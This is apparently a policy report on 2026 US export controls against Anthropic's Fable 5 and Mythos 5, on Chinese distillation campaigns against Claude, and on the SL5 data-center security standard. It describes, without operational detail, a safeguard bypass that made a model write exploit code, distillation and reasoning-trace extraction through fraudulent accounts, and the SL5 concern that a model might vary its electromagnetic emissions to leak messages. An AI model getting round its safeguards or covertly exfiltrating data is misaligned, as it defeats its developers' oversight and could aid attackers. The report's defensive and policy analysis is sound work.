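Officials and Anthropic give different accounts of June 12. In Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), a senior White House official describes export controls as a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei had asked for more time and information and promised nothing. A person close to Anthropic said the government had simply given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, with no details of the threat. Both accounts could be partly right, since officials could have set a deadline early in the afternoon and kept calling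 after it passed. The sources were all anonymous.

The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. By about 10 p.m., both models were offline worldwide. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

### How dangerous the bypass was

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, publicly defended the order and said the bypass made a cyber weapon operable. Officials also said that the National Security Agency had looked at Amazon's findings. They complained that Anthropic was not taking the problem seriously, which annoyed them more because the company had spent months warning that Mythos was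 too dangerous for the public. Peter Girnus, a security researcher whom Kahn quotes in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026), said the company had itself written the legal basis for the order and treated it as branding.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, the company said the technique had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It argued that no developer can make a model impossible to trick, so a government that recalled models over flaws of this size would stop every new release in the industry. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including its own small model Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could write the same exploit code. If that is right, China already had the capability that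 the order withheld from it.

Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted to make Fable 5 available again. But Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions a system's defenders would ask. More than 80 security executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. Anthropic says that Commerce's own AI testing center examined the safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. The government's letter contained no technical details, and Kessler added little in July except that the testing center handles such assessments. On the public evidence, the bypass did not justify withdrawing Fable 5.

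Officials had better grounds for worrying about Mythos 5. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad, that would get access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one of these was a South Korean telecommunications firm the administration suspected of ties to China, and that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off a telecommunications firm soon after the government asked. Some news reports named the South Korean firm as SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it with China.

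Export control often deals with foreign customers who have doubtful connections, usually by requiring a license for sales to those customers. The Fable 5 order applied to all users, including people who only wanted help with a spreadsheet.

### The legal basis

Normally, an exporter checks whether its product is on a published control list and whether the destination, the buyer or the intended use requires a license. If it needs a license, it applies to BIS, which consults the State, Defense and Energy departments before deciding. The exporter may not ship until BIS approves.

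BIS can also require a license for a product without adding it to the list, by sending one company a private "is informed" letter that takes effect immediately. Rozenshtein notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that BIS had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler confirmed that no other department had reviewed the letter to Anthropic and said the rules did not require such a review.

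Commerce did not publish the letter, and accounts of its legal basis vary. Some coverage even calls it an executive order. Reporters obtained copies, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions it cites:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.
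- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The letter required a license for any transfer of the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located," according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). It expressly included deemed exports, which Section 734.13(b) of the EAR treats as exports to the country where the foreign person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an engineer in Texas shows a controlled drawing to an Indian colleague at the next desk, the drawing legally counts as an export to India.

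The order was somewhat narrower than the ban on every foreign national that Anthropic and most of the press described, because the regulations do not count lawful permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons. It still applied to Anthropic's researchers on work visas and to almost everyone in Canada and Britain.

### Why Lockheed can obey a rule about foreigners

Lockheed can follow such a rule because it knows who works for it, who buys from it and what leaves its facilities. It can check an engineer's citizenship before giving them access to controlled drawings. Each F-35 sale to a foreign government takes so long to negotiate that waiting months for a license causes no delay. Prime contractors still break export rules. In 2024, Boeing agreed to pay $51 million to settle State Department charges over violations that included downloads of controlled data by employees in China,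 but Boeing had those employees' names and locations on file.

Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to "hundreds of millions of people." That number probably counts everyone who had access to the model, since few of them can have tried it in three days. Anthropic knew very little about any of them beyond an email address, a rough location based on their internet address, and perhaps a payment card. With only these details, a French student in Boston with an American bank card looks the same as her American roommate, and an American on holiday in Paris could be mistaken for a French user.

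Many users don't have an account with Anthropic. A company that builds a tax assistant on Claude sends its own customers' questions through the API under a single account, so one account can represent thousands of strangers. Cloud marketplaces put Amazon, Google or Microsoft between Anthropic and the customer. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5, had developers working from Canada. Anthropic would have had to get that information from Legion, and do the same for every other business customer, before the order took effect, but the order took effect immediately.

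The explanation is weaker for Mythos 5. Anthropic knew who its Glasswing partners were and could in principle have kept the model running for any partner that promised to let only Americans use it. But each partner would have had to find its foreign employees and lock them out the same evening, and Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations.

The order was harder for Anthropic to obey than it would have been for Lockheed, which recruits and assigns its engineers with these rules in mind. Anthropic had not done so, though it presumably knows its employees' nationalities as well as Lockheed does. Rozenshtein pointed out that a ban on foreign staff could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

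### Whether answering a question is an export

Legal experts doubted that the order was lawful, mainly because users of an AI service never receive the model. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, distinguished between controls on the weights, on the model's answers, and on any use of the model.

Export law fits model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers don't receive the weights, so controlling the weights would restrict only employees who can access them. Commerce could also argue that some of the models' answers contain information needed to develop controlled hacking tools. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds that the letter was about the models and did not mention individual answers or identify any controlled product they would help develop.

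The law fits use of the model worst. BIS said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software over the internet is not an export if the provider hands over no technology or source code. The opinions were still on the BIS website in June, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. The bill suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

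Commerce might reply that someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train a copy, so access amounts to a slow release of the technology. A Harvard Law Review essay compares this with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule excludes object code even though a skilled engineer can work backward from it to the source code. The essay also calls it odd that Commerce restricted users in every country under a provision about military intelligence in particular countries.

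Rozenshtein, writing before the letter's text was public, thought the government had "at least a facially plausible" legal framework. The two analyses that worked from the letter are more skeptical, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether Commerce had gone through the interagency review and public notice that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control.

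No court has answered these questions. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech sued on June 23, and Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that it dropped the case once its access came back. Anthropic criticized the order but obeyed it. The company had fought the Pentagon's designation in two courts, but a designation could only lose it customers, while defying an export order could have led to criminal charges just as it was preparing to list its shares. The government had failed to get Anthropic to comply through months of contract bargaining, but the export order achieved this in five hours, even though the company thought the government was wrong and a court may reject the order's legal basis.

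### The return of the two models

Herrera and Nolan reported that both models were still offline on the evening of June 18, and the letter from the four members of Congress, dated the same day, mentions the model's "continued unavailability." Some web pages wrongly claim that Fable 5 came back that day with nationality checks.

Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5. On June 26, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a license to provide Mythos 5 to organizations named in an annex, to those organizations' foreign employees, or to Anthropic's own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are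 back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

So at the first opportunity, the government stopped restricting access by nationality and approved specific companies instead. A British engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5 again, but an American at an unlisted company could not. The arrangement resembles one Lockheed would know, an export license that names the foreign company and covers its staff.

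On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on both models in a letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1 with a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks customers' harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

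In *Redeploying Fable 5*, Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give it early access to models that are more capable in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, for testing before a broad release
- to tell it quickly about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- to put staff and computing power into joint research
- to work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

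Anthropic was also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of bypasses. It would rate how much a bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do, and how easily someone could find it. Judging by Anthropic's own tests, Amazon's technique would rate low on at least the first measure.

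These promises are looser than a contractor's duties. Under the DFARS clause, a contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours, while Anthropic promised to notify officials "quickly." None of these promises concerns who Anthropic's users are.

### What it would take to check users

A developer with several months' notice could comply with some version of the order. The obvious methods are blocking access by country, selling only to businesses, and checking identity documents.

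Blocking by country is cheap, and Anthropic already keeps its models from users in adversary countries, according to Axios. People get around these blocks with fake accounts or software that disguises their location. Blocking every country except the United States would cost much more, since about a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from abroad. It also would not satisfy a rule about nationality, because foreigners living in the United States could still use the models.

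If Anthropic sold Fable 5 only to businesses, it would give up subscriptions from individuals, which brought in less than a fifth of its revenue in 2025. Employers could screen their staff, since they generally know who is foreign. But a multinational bank would have to keep the model from most of its employees, and any business that had built a public product on Claude would also have to screen its customers. The June 26 letter avoided the problem with employees by letting approved organizations' foreign staff use the model.

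Only an identity check would enforce the rule as Lutnick wrote it. Each user would need to show a passport or proof of permanent residency, since a driver's license does not prove citizenship. If each check cost a dollar and Anthropic had 200 million users, the total would be $200 million, a little over 1 percent of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue as reported by Bloomberg. Anthropic could afford that. The bigger problems are that some users would leave rather than upload a passport, and that the resulting passport database would be a valuable target for foreign intelligence services.

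An identity check also proves only who opened the account. A foreign intelligence service can pay an American to open one, or steal an American's password. A nationality rule would reliably exclude only honest foreign users, including hospitals and banks trying to repair their software. CEPA, a research organization in Washington, argued that the order hurt cyber defenders for this reason. The nationality rule would also have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5.

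Foreign customers noticed how easily Washington could cut them off. The Japanese developer Sakana advertised a model as having frontier capability "without the risk of export controls," according to Lawfare. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) contrasts the order with the administration's own program to promote American AI abroad. A government that buys the F-35 knows from the start that the United States can end its access to the aircraft, but a law firm in Toronto has little reason to expect that of a software subscription. The law firm can also switch suppliers much more easily than an air force can.

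### What companies and Commerce have done since

Anthropic announced no nationality checks when it brought Fable 5 back, and it still sells to individuals. Its page for a successor model, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists the model as available to ordinary subscribers and through three cloud providers. In 2025, OpenAI had begun asking some API customers for a government ID before they could use certain models. That check makes one identifiable person answerable for an organization, and OpenAI accepts documents from many countries.

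Approving access by organization has proved easier to copy. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners, Fortune (2026) reported, and said it would release the model more widely in the coming weeks. OpenAI had received no export order, but it had received a request from the administration and had seen what happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the voluntary testing process.

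In November, BIS issued a general rule that covers remote access to computing power but not to models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it to stop foreign companies from renting computing power in third countries that they are not allowed to buy. The rule took effect on November 19. A seller now needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a large amount of computing power to companies that are based, or have parent companies based, in China or other arms-embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

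The new rule avoids both of the June order's main problems. The license attaches to the chips, which are physical goods that export law plainly covers, so the government doesn't have to argue that remote use of a computer is an export. The test is where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, which a data center can find out about a business renting hundreds of chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says BIS expects exporters to keep records of those checks. The rule also covers some AI services, because a license is required when remote computing power is used to train or supply models for companies from the listed countries, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), but it doesn't require anyone to check the nationality of individual Claude users.

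The same rule deleted the control-list entry for model weights, the part of an AI model that export law fits best. The Biden administration had created the entry in January 2025, and the Trump administration had never enforced it.

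## Distillation campaigns and a capability sold by the query

Lockheed Martin delivers whole aircraft to its customers, while Anthropic gives its customers a model's answers but keeps the weights. Customers can still use those answers to train another model, a process called distillation, because each answer is an example of how the original model handles a problem.

In distillation, a strong "teacher" model answers a large set of questions, and a weaker "student" model trains on the answers until it responds in a similar way. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Most leading developers forbid customers to distill their models, but American companies and officials say Chinese competitors do it anyway.

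### The February 2026 accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of copying Claude's abilities. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

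| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted | What linked the accounts to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewriting politically sensitive questions to satisfy censors | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step work with software tools, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | Metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
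| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fit its public product plans |

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The companies reached Claude through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network operated more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with other customers' ordinary ones. A typical request, such as an instruction to analyze data carefully and explain the reasoning, looks harmless. Anthropic says it recognized the campaigns because variations of the same request arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

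Anthropic attributed all three campaigns with "high confidence," based partly on internet addresses and in some cases on help from other companies that had seen the same activity. But the announcement included none of the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution. In the Su Bin case, by contrast, prosecutors had the hackers' emails and a guilty plea. Anthropic also used the announcement to argue for controls on chip exports, which it had long supported.

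CNN asked all three companies for comment, but Liu (2026), in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, reports no reply from any of them. Financial Express' *‘Anthropic has to pay Billions for Theft’* quotes Elon Musk and other critics who called Anthropic a hypocrite because it had trained Claude on other people's work. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic's standing to complain, but it has no bearing on whether the campaigns happened.

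### What OpenAI, Google and the government added

OpenAI had already made a similar accusation in January 2025, when it said it had seen signs that DeepSeek distilled its models, according to Mint's *Why ‘distillation’ has become the scariest word for AI companies*. It repeated the charge in a February 2026 memo to the House committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. Google also published a report on hostile distillation in 2026. Collins reported in *‘Extraction and distillation’* that the State Department sent a cable in April asking its diplomats to raise the problem with foreign governments, and that the cable named the same three companies as Anthropic had.

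Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), a Spanish-language summary, gives the report's other totals: more than 23 million for Moonshot over the same months, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in two weeks of July, and 3.4 million for Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.AI. Together these come to about 190 million, more than eleven times the February total.

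Anthropic's June figure for Alibaba was much lower. The News International's *Alibaba's 28.8m exchanges reveal China's AI extraction strategy* reports that Anthropic told senators about 28.8 million exchanges since April. Either most of the traffic came after June, or Anthropic later found more of the earlier traffic.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the most serious public accusation, which also has the weakest public evidence. He said Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, a model whose coding ability had alarmed American investors. Moonshot credited the model's performance to its own changes to the architecture, according to The Indian Express' *China accuses US of ‘AI hegemonism’, threatens countermeasures over potential probes*. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers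 saw no evidence for the accusation.

Moonshot had less than four weeks to collect Fable 5's answers and train Kimi K3 on them, because Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from July 1, and Kimi K3 came out in July. That might be enough for a late round of training, but Anthropic says only one of the distillation cases in its September report involved a Fable model. Infobae reports that Z.AI tried to distill Fable and gave up because the defenses were too strong, and that the questions Moonshot relayed went mostly to Anthropic's Opus models.

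In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI repeated the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies name six companies and say they acted "likely with Chinese government awareness." They also say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

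### How much a copier gains

The advisory concludes from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' model development. That scale shows how much the companies wanted Claude's answers, but not how much the answers helped.

Some model capabilities can be copied cheaply. In early 2025, researchers at Berkeley said they had recreated OpenAI's reasoning model for $450, and a team from Stanford and the University of Washington said it had built a reasoning model for less than $50 in computing, according to CNBC's *How DeepSeek used distillation to train its artificial intelligence model*. Both teams started from a finished model that Alibaba had released for free, so these figures cover only the last step. A Shanghai Jiao Tong University team used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to further train another Alibaba model, according to The Standard's *China taps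 US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The smallest campaign in Anthropic's February announcement, DeepSeek's, involved 150,000 exchanges, about 30 times as many.

Anthropic says its own experiments showed that distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies had collected, and that the gains spread beyond the subjects of those exchanges. A student model could become more useful for biological or cyber attacks even when few of the answers dealt with either, because it had learned general reasoning. The student did not inherit Claude's safeguards. This is the most worrying finding about distillation, but Anthropic reports it in a few sentences without test scores, and the company has an interest in the conclusion.

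Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and reached a more modest view of distillation. It reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published by The Straits Times, that the technique can preserve selected skills in smaller, cheaper systems but can't reproduce a leading model's full abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power.

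The best evidence that distillation matters is that two Chinese companies reportedly slowed down when it became harder. Z.AI missed its November date for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to an unnamed source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Another source said the safeguards had slowed Moonshot, which turned to models from Google and Meta instead, according to a Chinese summary of the same Reuters report, etnet's *【ＡＩ】路透：智譜、月之暗面或推遲發布旗艦模型，因美設芯片限制及防蒸餾措施* (2026). If the sources are right, these companies rely on the outputs of American models to keep to their schedules. They also rely on chips. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

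Someone who steals the weights has none of these delays and gets every ability the model has, including ones nobody thought to ask about. A distiller needs a good model to start from and the chips to train it, gets only an approximation of some skills, and has to come back whenever the original improves. Losing the weights is therefore much worse. But distillation requires no break-in, and the usual defenses against theft don't stop it. Limiting outgoing data, for example, helps protect the weights, but distillers learn from answers the company sends out on purpose.

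### How the United States controls weapons after a sale

Arms exporters also worry about what customers do with a product after receiving it. The retransfer promise that F-35 buyers make is a general requirement of the Arms Export Control Act, which also makes foreign governments get US consent before using American weapons for an undeclared purpose.

The government then checks on buyers through what it calls end-use monitoring. The Defense Department's Golden Sentry program follows up on weapons that one government has sold to another. For sensitive items such as Stinger anti-aircraft missiles, officials visit the storage sites and count the weapons by serial number. The State Department's Blue Lantern program covers sales that companies make directly. Embassy staff may visit a buyer before the department approves a license, to check whether the buyer is real and has a plausible use for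 the goods.

The United States also withholds some technology from the weapons it sells abroad. Export versions of the Abrams tank lack the depleted uranium armor of the American version, and foreign partners in the F-35 program do not get the aircraft's source code.

These checks often fall behind. In January 2024, the Pentagon's inspector general reported that inventories were overdue for about $1 billion of the $1.7 billion in closely tracked equipment sent to Ukraine. The delays did not mean that anyone had diverted the equipment. Monitoring can recover from them because each missile is a single object with a serial number, and the government that owns it will want spare parts. An answer from Claude has no serial number, and the customer can copy it any number of times.

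### Where the commercial versions fail

AI companies run some of the same customer checks as Blue Lantern, but they set different rules. OpenAI and Google have sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, according to a Financial Times report cited in the Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why*. The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as likely to have ties to the Chinese military, but the list restricts only the Pentagon's own purchasing. In June, OpenAI suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba over suspected distillation.

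Anthropic's stricter rule didn't keep Alibaba out either. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. A government that misuses American missiles can't buy more under another name. Chinese developers also buy saved conversations from resellers, so they can train on Claude's answers without an account.

AI companies have an advantage over arms exporters in monitoring usage, because they can watch requests as they arrive instead of inspecting a warehouse months later. But they see only the request, and the use they want to prevent happens later, when someone in Beijing or Hangzhou trains a model on the answer.

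Distillers have also learned to make their requests look ordinary. Infobae reports that Moonshot secretly sent Claude about 300,000 of its customers' questions over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Questions from real customers are unlikely to show the repetition that exposed the campaigns in February. Distillers also spread their requests over several developers and cloud providers, so no company sees the whole pattern. The three agencies recommend that companies share what they see, and Anthropic says it already does.

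Leading models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and a student model can learn more from a worked solution than from the final answer alone. Developers therefore hide these reasoning traces from customers. The closest defense equivalent is an export tank sold without some of its armor. That armor is much harder to get because it was never installed, while the model still produces the hidden reasoning. Anthropic describes one company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract the traces. Nearly all failed, but the company used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

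The agencies also recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them less useful for training. This could work well against a company that doesn't notice, but according to the advisory, Chinese companies have systems for checking the quality of the answers they collect. An honest customer whom the developer wrongly suspects probably has no such system and would get worse answers without knowing why, whereas arms buyers usually know which version they have bought.

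A ban on distillation in the terms of service is the commercial equivalent of requiring consent before retransfer. It is the weakest of these measures because a developer can do little more than close the accounts of those who break it. The Straits Times notes that distillation is not illegal in itself, although using fake accounts and stolen credit cards can be.

The US government can punish foreign companies, but it has other interests to balance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a license to receive US technology. In June, *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026) had reported that the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions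 with China. When Reuters asked about distillation in November, the Commerce Department pointed to earlier statements such as Bessent's.

Beijing rejects the premise, and its commerce ministry said American companies had distilled Chinese models too, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates as Beijing accuses Washington*. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Washington denied Turkey the F-35 by expelling it from the program, but a company banned from Claude keeps everything it has already learned from the model.

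### Answers that contain controlled data

Even if nobody copies the model, its answers may contain technical data that export law controls. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that ITAR and the EAR define controlled information by its content, so it doesn't matter whether an engineer or a model wrote it. If Lockheed would need a license to email a design for a missile part, a chatbot's answer containing that design would need one too.

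Current models can probably produce such information. The Law Reform Institute tested models from four leading American developers with the help of an expert who used to analyze export cases for the State Department. Every model answered plain questions with information that likely counted as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapons. The testers didn't build anything from the answers, so the information may have been wrong.

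This legal theory is stronger than the one behind the Fable 5 order. The Commerce Department's old opinions exempted remote use of software only if the provider handed over no technology, and a controlled design in a model's answer counts as technology. The Just Security article identifies the developer as the most likely exporter, because it decides who gets access. Civil penalties don't require intent, so a developer could be liable even if a user tricked the model.

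The developer's best argument is that models learn mostly from public sources, and both sets of rules exempt published information. This exemption covers many answers but not all, because a model can combine scattered public facts into a design that nobody has published, and giving that design to one customer does not publish it.

Lockheed can have specialists spend hours deciding whether a drawing is export-controlled, but a model answers in seconds, often to a user whose nationality the developer doesn't know. Refusing every question about aerospace or advanced manufacturing would deny answers to students and ordinary engineers as well as spies. The article proposes strict rules for the most sensitive subjects and looser ones elsewhere, taking into account what foreign models can already provide. That is sensible, but developers need the State and Commerce departments to identify the most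 sensitive subjects.

Even a perfect filter for controlled data would not stop distillation. If Anthropic is right that a student model picks up general reasoning, a competitor could improve its weapons research with millions of answers about ordinary programming, none of which needs a license.

Developers have a clearer way to comply with export controls inside their own offices. Foreign employees may use unreleased models with fewer safeguards, and if a model gives one of them controlled information, that could count as a deemed export. Defense contractors and universities manage this risk with technology control plans, which set out who may see what, how the organization logs access, and how it trains and audits its staff. An AI company could use a similar plan without excluding foreign researchers, because it can record what its employees ask.

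## The SL5 Standard and the problem of serving customers from a sealed data center

Stolen weights are worth much more to a competitor than distilled answers, and a company that sells answers worldwide has to keep copies of its weights in many places. In March 2026, Thiergart's task force published the first version of its *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a design for data centers that could resist even the top-priority operations of a leading intelligence service. The standard takes many of its rules from classified defense work, including the requirement that the network be isolated, which prevents it from serving outside customers.

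### Copies of the weights

A server can answer requests only if the model's weights are in its chips' memory. A model of about one terabyte fits in a single server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, but each server can handle only a limited number of conversations at once. A company with millions of users therefore runs many copies of the model. It spreads them over several regions to shorten delays, find enough electricity, and satisfy customers who want their data to stay in their own country.

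Selling through cloud providers creates more copies of a model. Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, its service for selling access to other companies' models, says that Amazon copies each developer's model into accounts that its Bedrock team runs, with a separate account in each region. Developers have no access to these accounts, so Anthropic can't see Bedrock customers' questions, but it depends on Amazon's staff to guard those copies of Claude. Bedrock has offered Claude models from Frankfurt, Tokyo, Mumbai and Sydney, among other places, and Microsoft has offered OpenAI's models from Sweden, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025, OpenAI announced a large data center campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 would build.

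A classified aircraft design spreads much more slowly, because Lockheed can share it only with cleared subcontractors that need it for a contract. Lockheed also needs the government's permission to send the design abroad. But an AI company usually needs no license to put its weights in a friendly country, now that the Commerce Department has removed model weights from its export control list.

Model weights are more like a finished F-35 than its design. Hundreds of the jets are based at foreign airfields, and each contains secret materials and software. The United States accepts this because allied air forces guard the aircraft and the Pentagon requires anti-tamper measures in exported weapons, which make sensitive parts hard to open, copy or study. Weights in a Frankfurt data center need similar protection, because the company can't run its model there while keeping the weights at home.

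### What the SL5 Standard requires

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the main catalog of security controls for US federal computer systems. An overlay keeps the catalog's rules and specifies what to add or set differently. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, which the *SL5 Control Catalog* describes as the Pentagon's standard for cloud providers that handle secret information. Contributors include senior security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, although the *Standard* states that contributing does not imply endorsement.

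The outermost layer of protection is the building. All computers with access to the protected models must be in Red Zones, which are rooms built to parts of Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), the rules for SCIFs. Red Zones have continuous walls, floors and ceilings, soundproofing, and no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter one at a time through a pair of interlocking doors. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and nobody may bring in a wireless device.

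The rooms also need shielding against attacks that read a computer's electromagnetic emissions, a danger the military knows by the code name TEMPEST. Server racks with the most sensitive models need a further shield that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power. The standard also calls for shielding because an advanced model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send messages out, a risk no SCIF designer has had to consider.

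The SL5 Network is inside the Red Zones and has no connection to any outside network. It can link several sites over encrypted lines, so researchers in a San Francisco office could use it from a Red Zone there. The weights are in smaller isolated areas within this network, called weight enclaves. Each enclave must be in a single building and may run only software that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Researchers can't write and run code interactively inside an enclave, but they can experiment more freely in the surrounding network.

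The last layer is a hardware limit on how much data can leave an enclave each second. A leading model's weights are far larger than the useful results of running it, so a slow enough connection lets the results out but makes copying the weights take too long. The limit still works if an attacker has taken over the software undetected. Anything larger than the limit allows must travel on encrypted disks. The task force acknowledges that the limit could prevent companies from training one model across several distant sites. As a speculative workaround, it suggests physically delivering updates between sites once a day.

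| Existing defense practice | What the SL5 Standard changes |
|---|---|
| A government official accredits each secure room | The company's own chief security officer or site manager does it |
| The government investigates and clears staff | The company vets staff under its own five-tier system |
| Protected conduits carry unencrypted traffic between secure areas | Traffic from weight enclaves needs them even when it is encrypted |
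| Contractors use encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency | Companies put two commercial devices from different suppliers in series, and may use certified ones if the government helps |
| Software scans incoming files for malicious code | Companies also screen incoming data for text or images that could manipulate or poison a model |

The rules on conduits and incoming data are stricter than the originals, but the other three changes are weaker substitutes for what the government provides. The task force calls private vetting inherently limited, and says that encryption devices certified by the National Security Agency meet a higher standard than the minimum it sets for commercial ones. Self-accreditation also creates a conflict of interest, because a company that has spent billions of dollars on a data center has a strong reason to pass its own rooms. The task force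 lists self-accreditation among its open questions, along with the exact bandwidth limits. Adding an outside inspector who can refuse approval would be an easy improvement and would not require the company to take a government contract.

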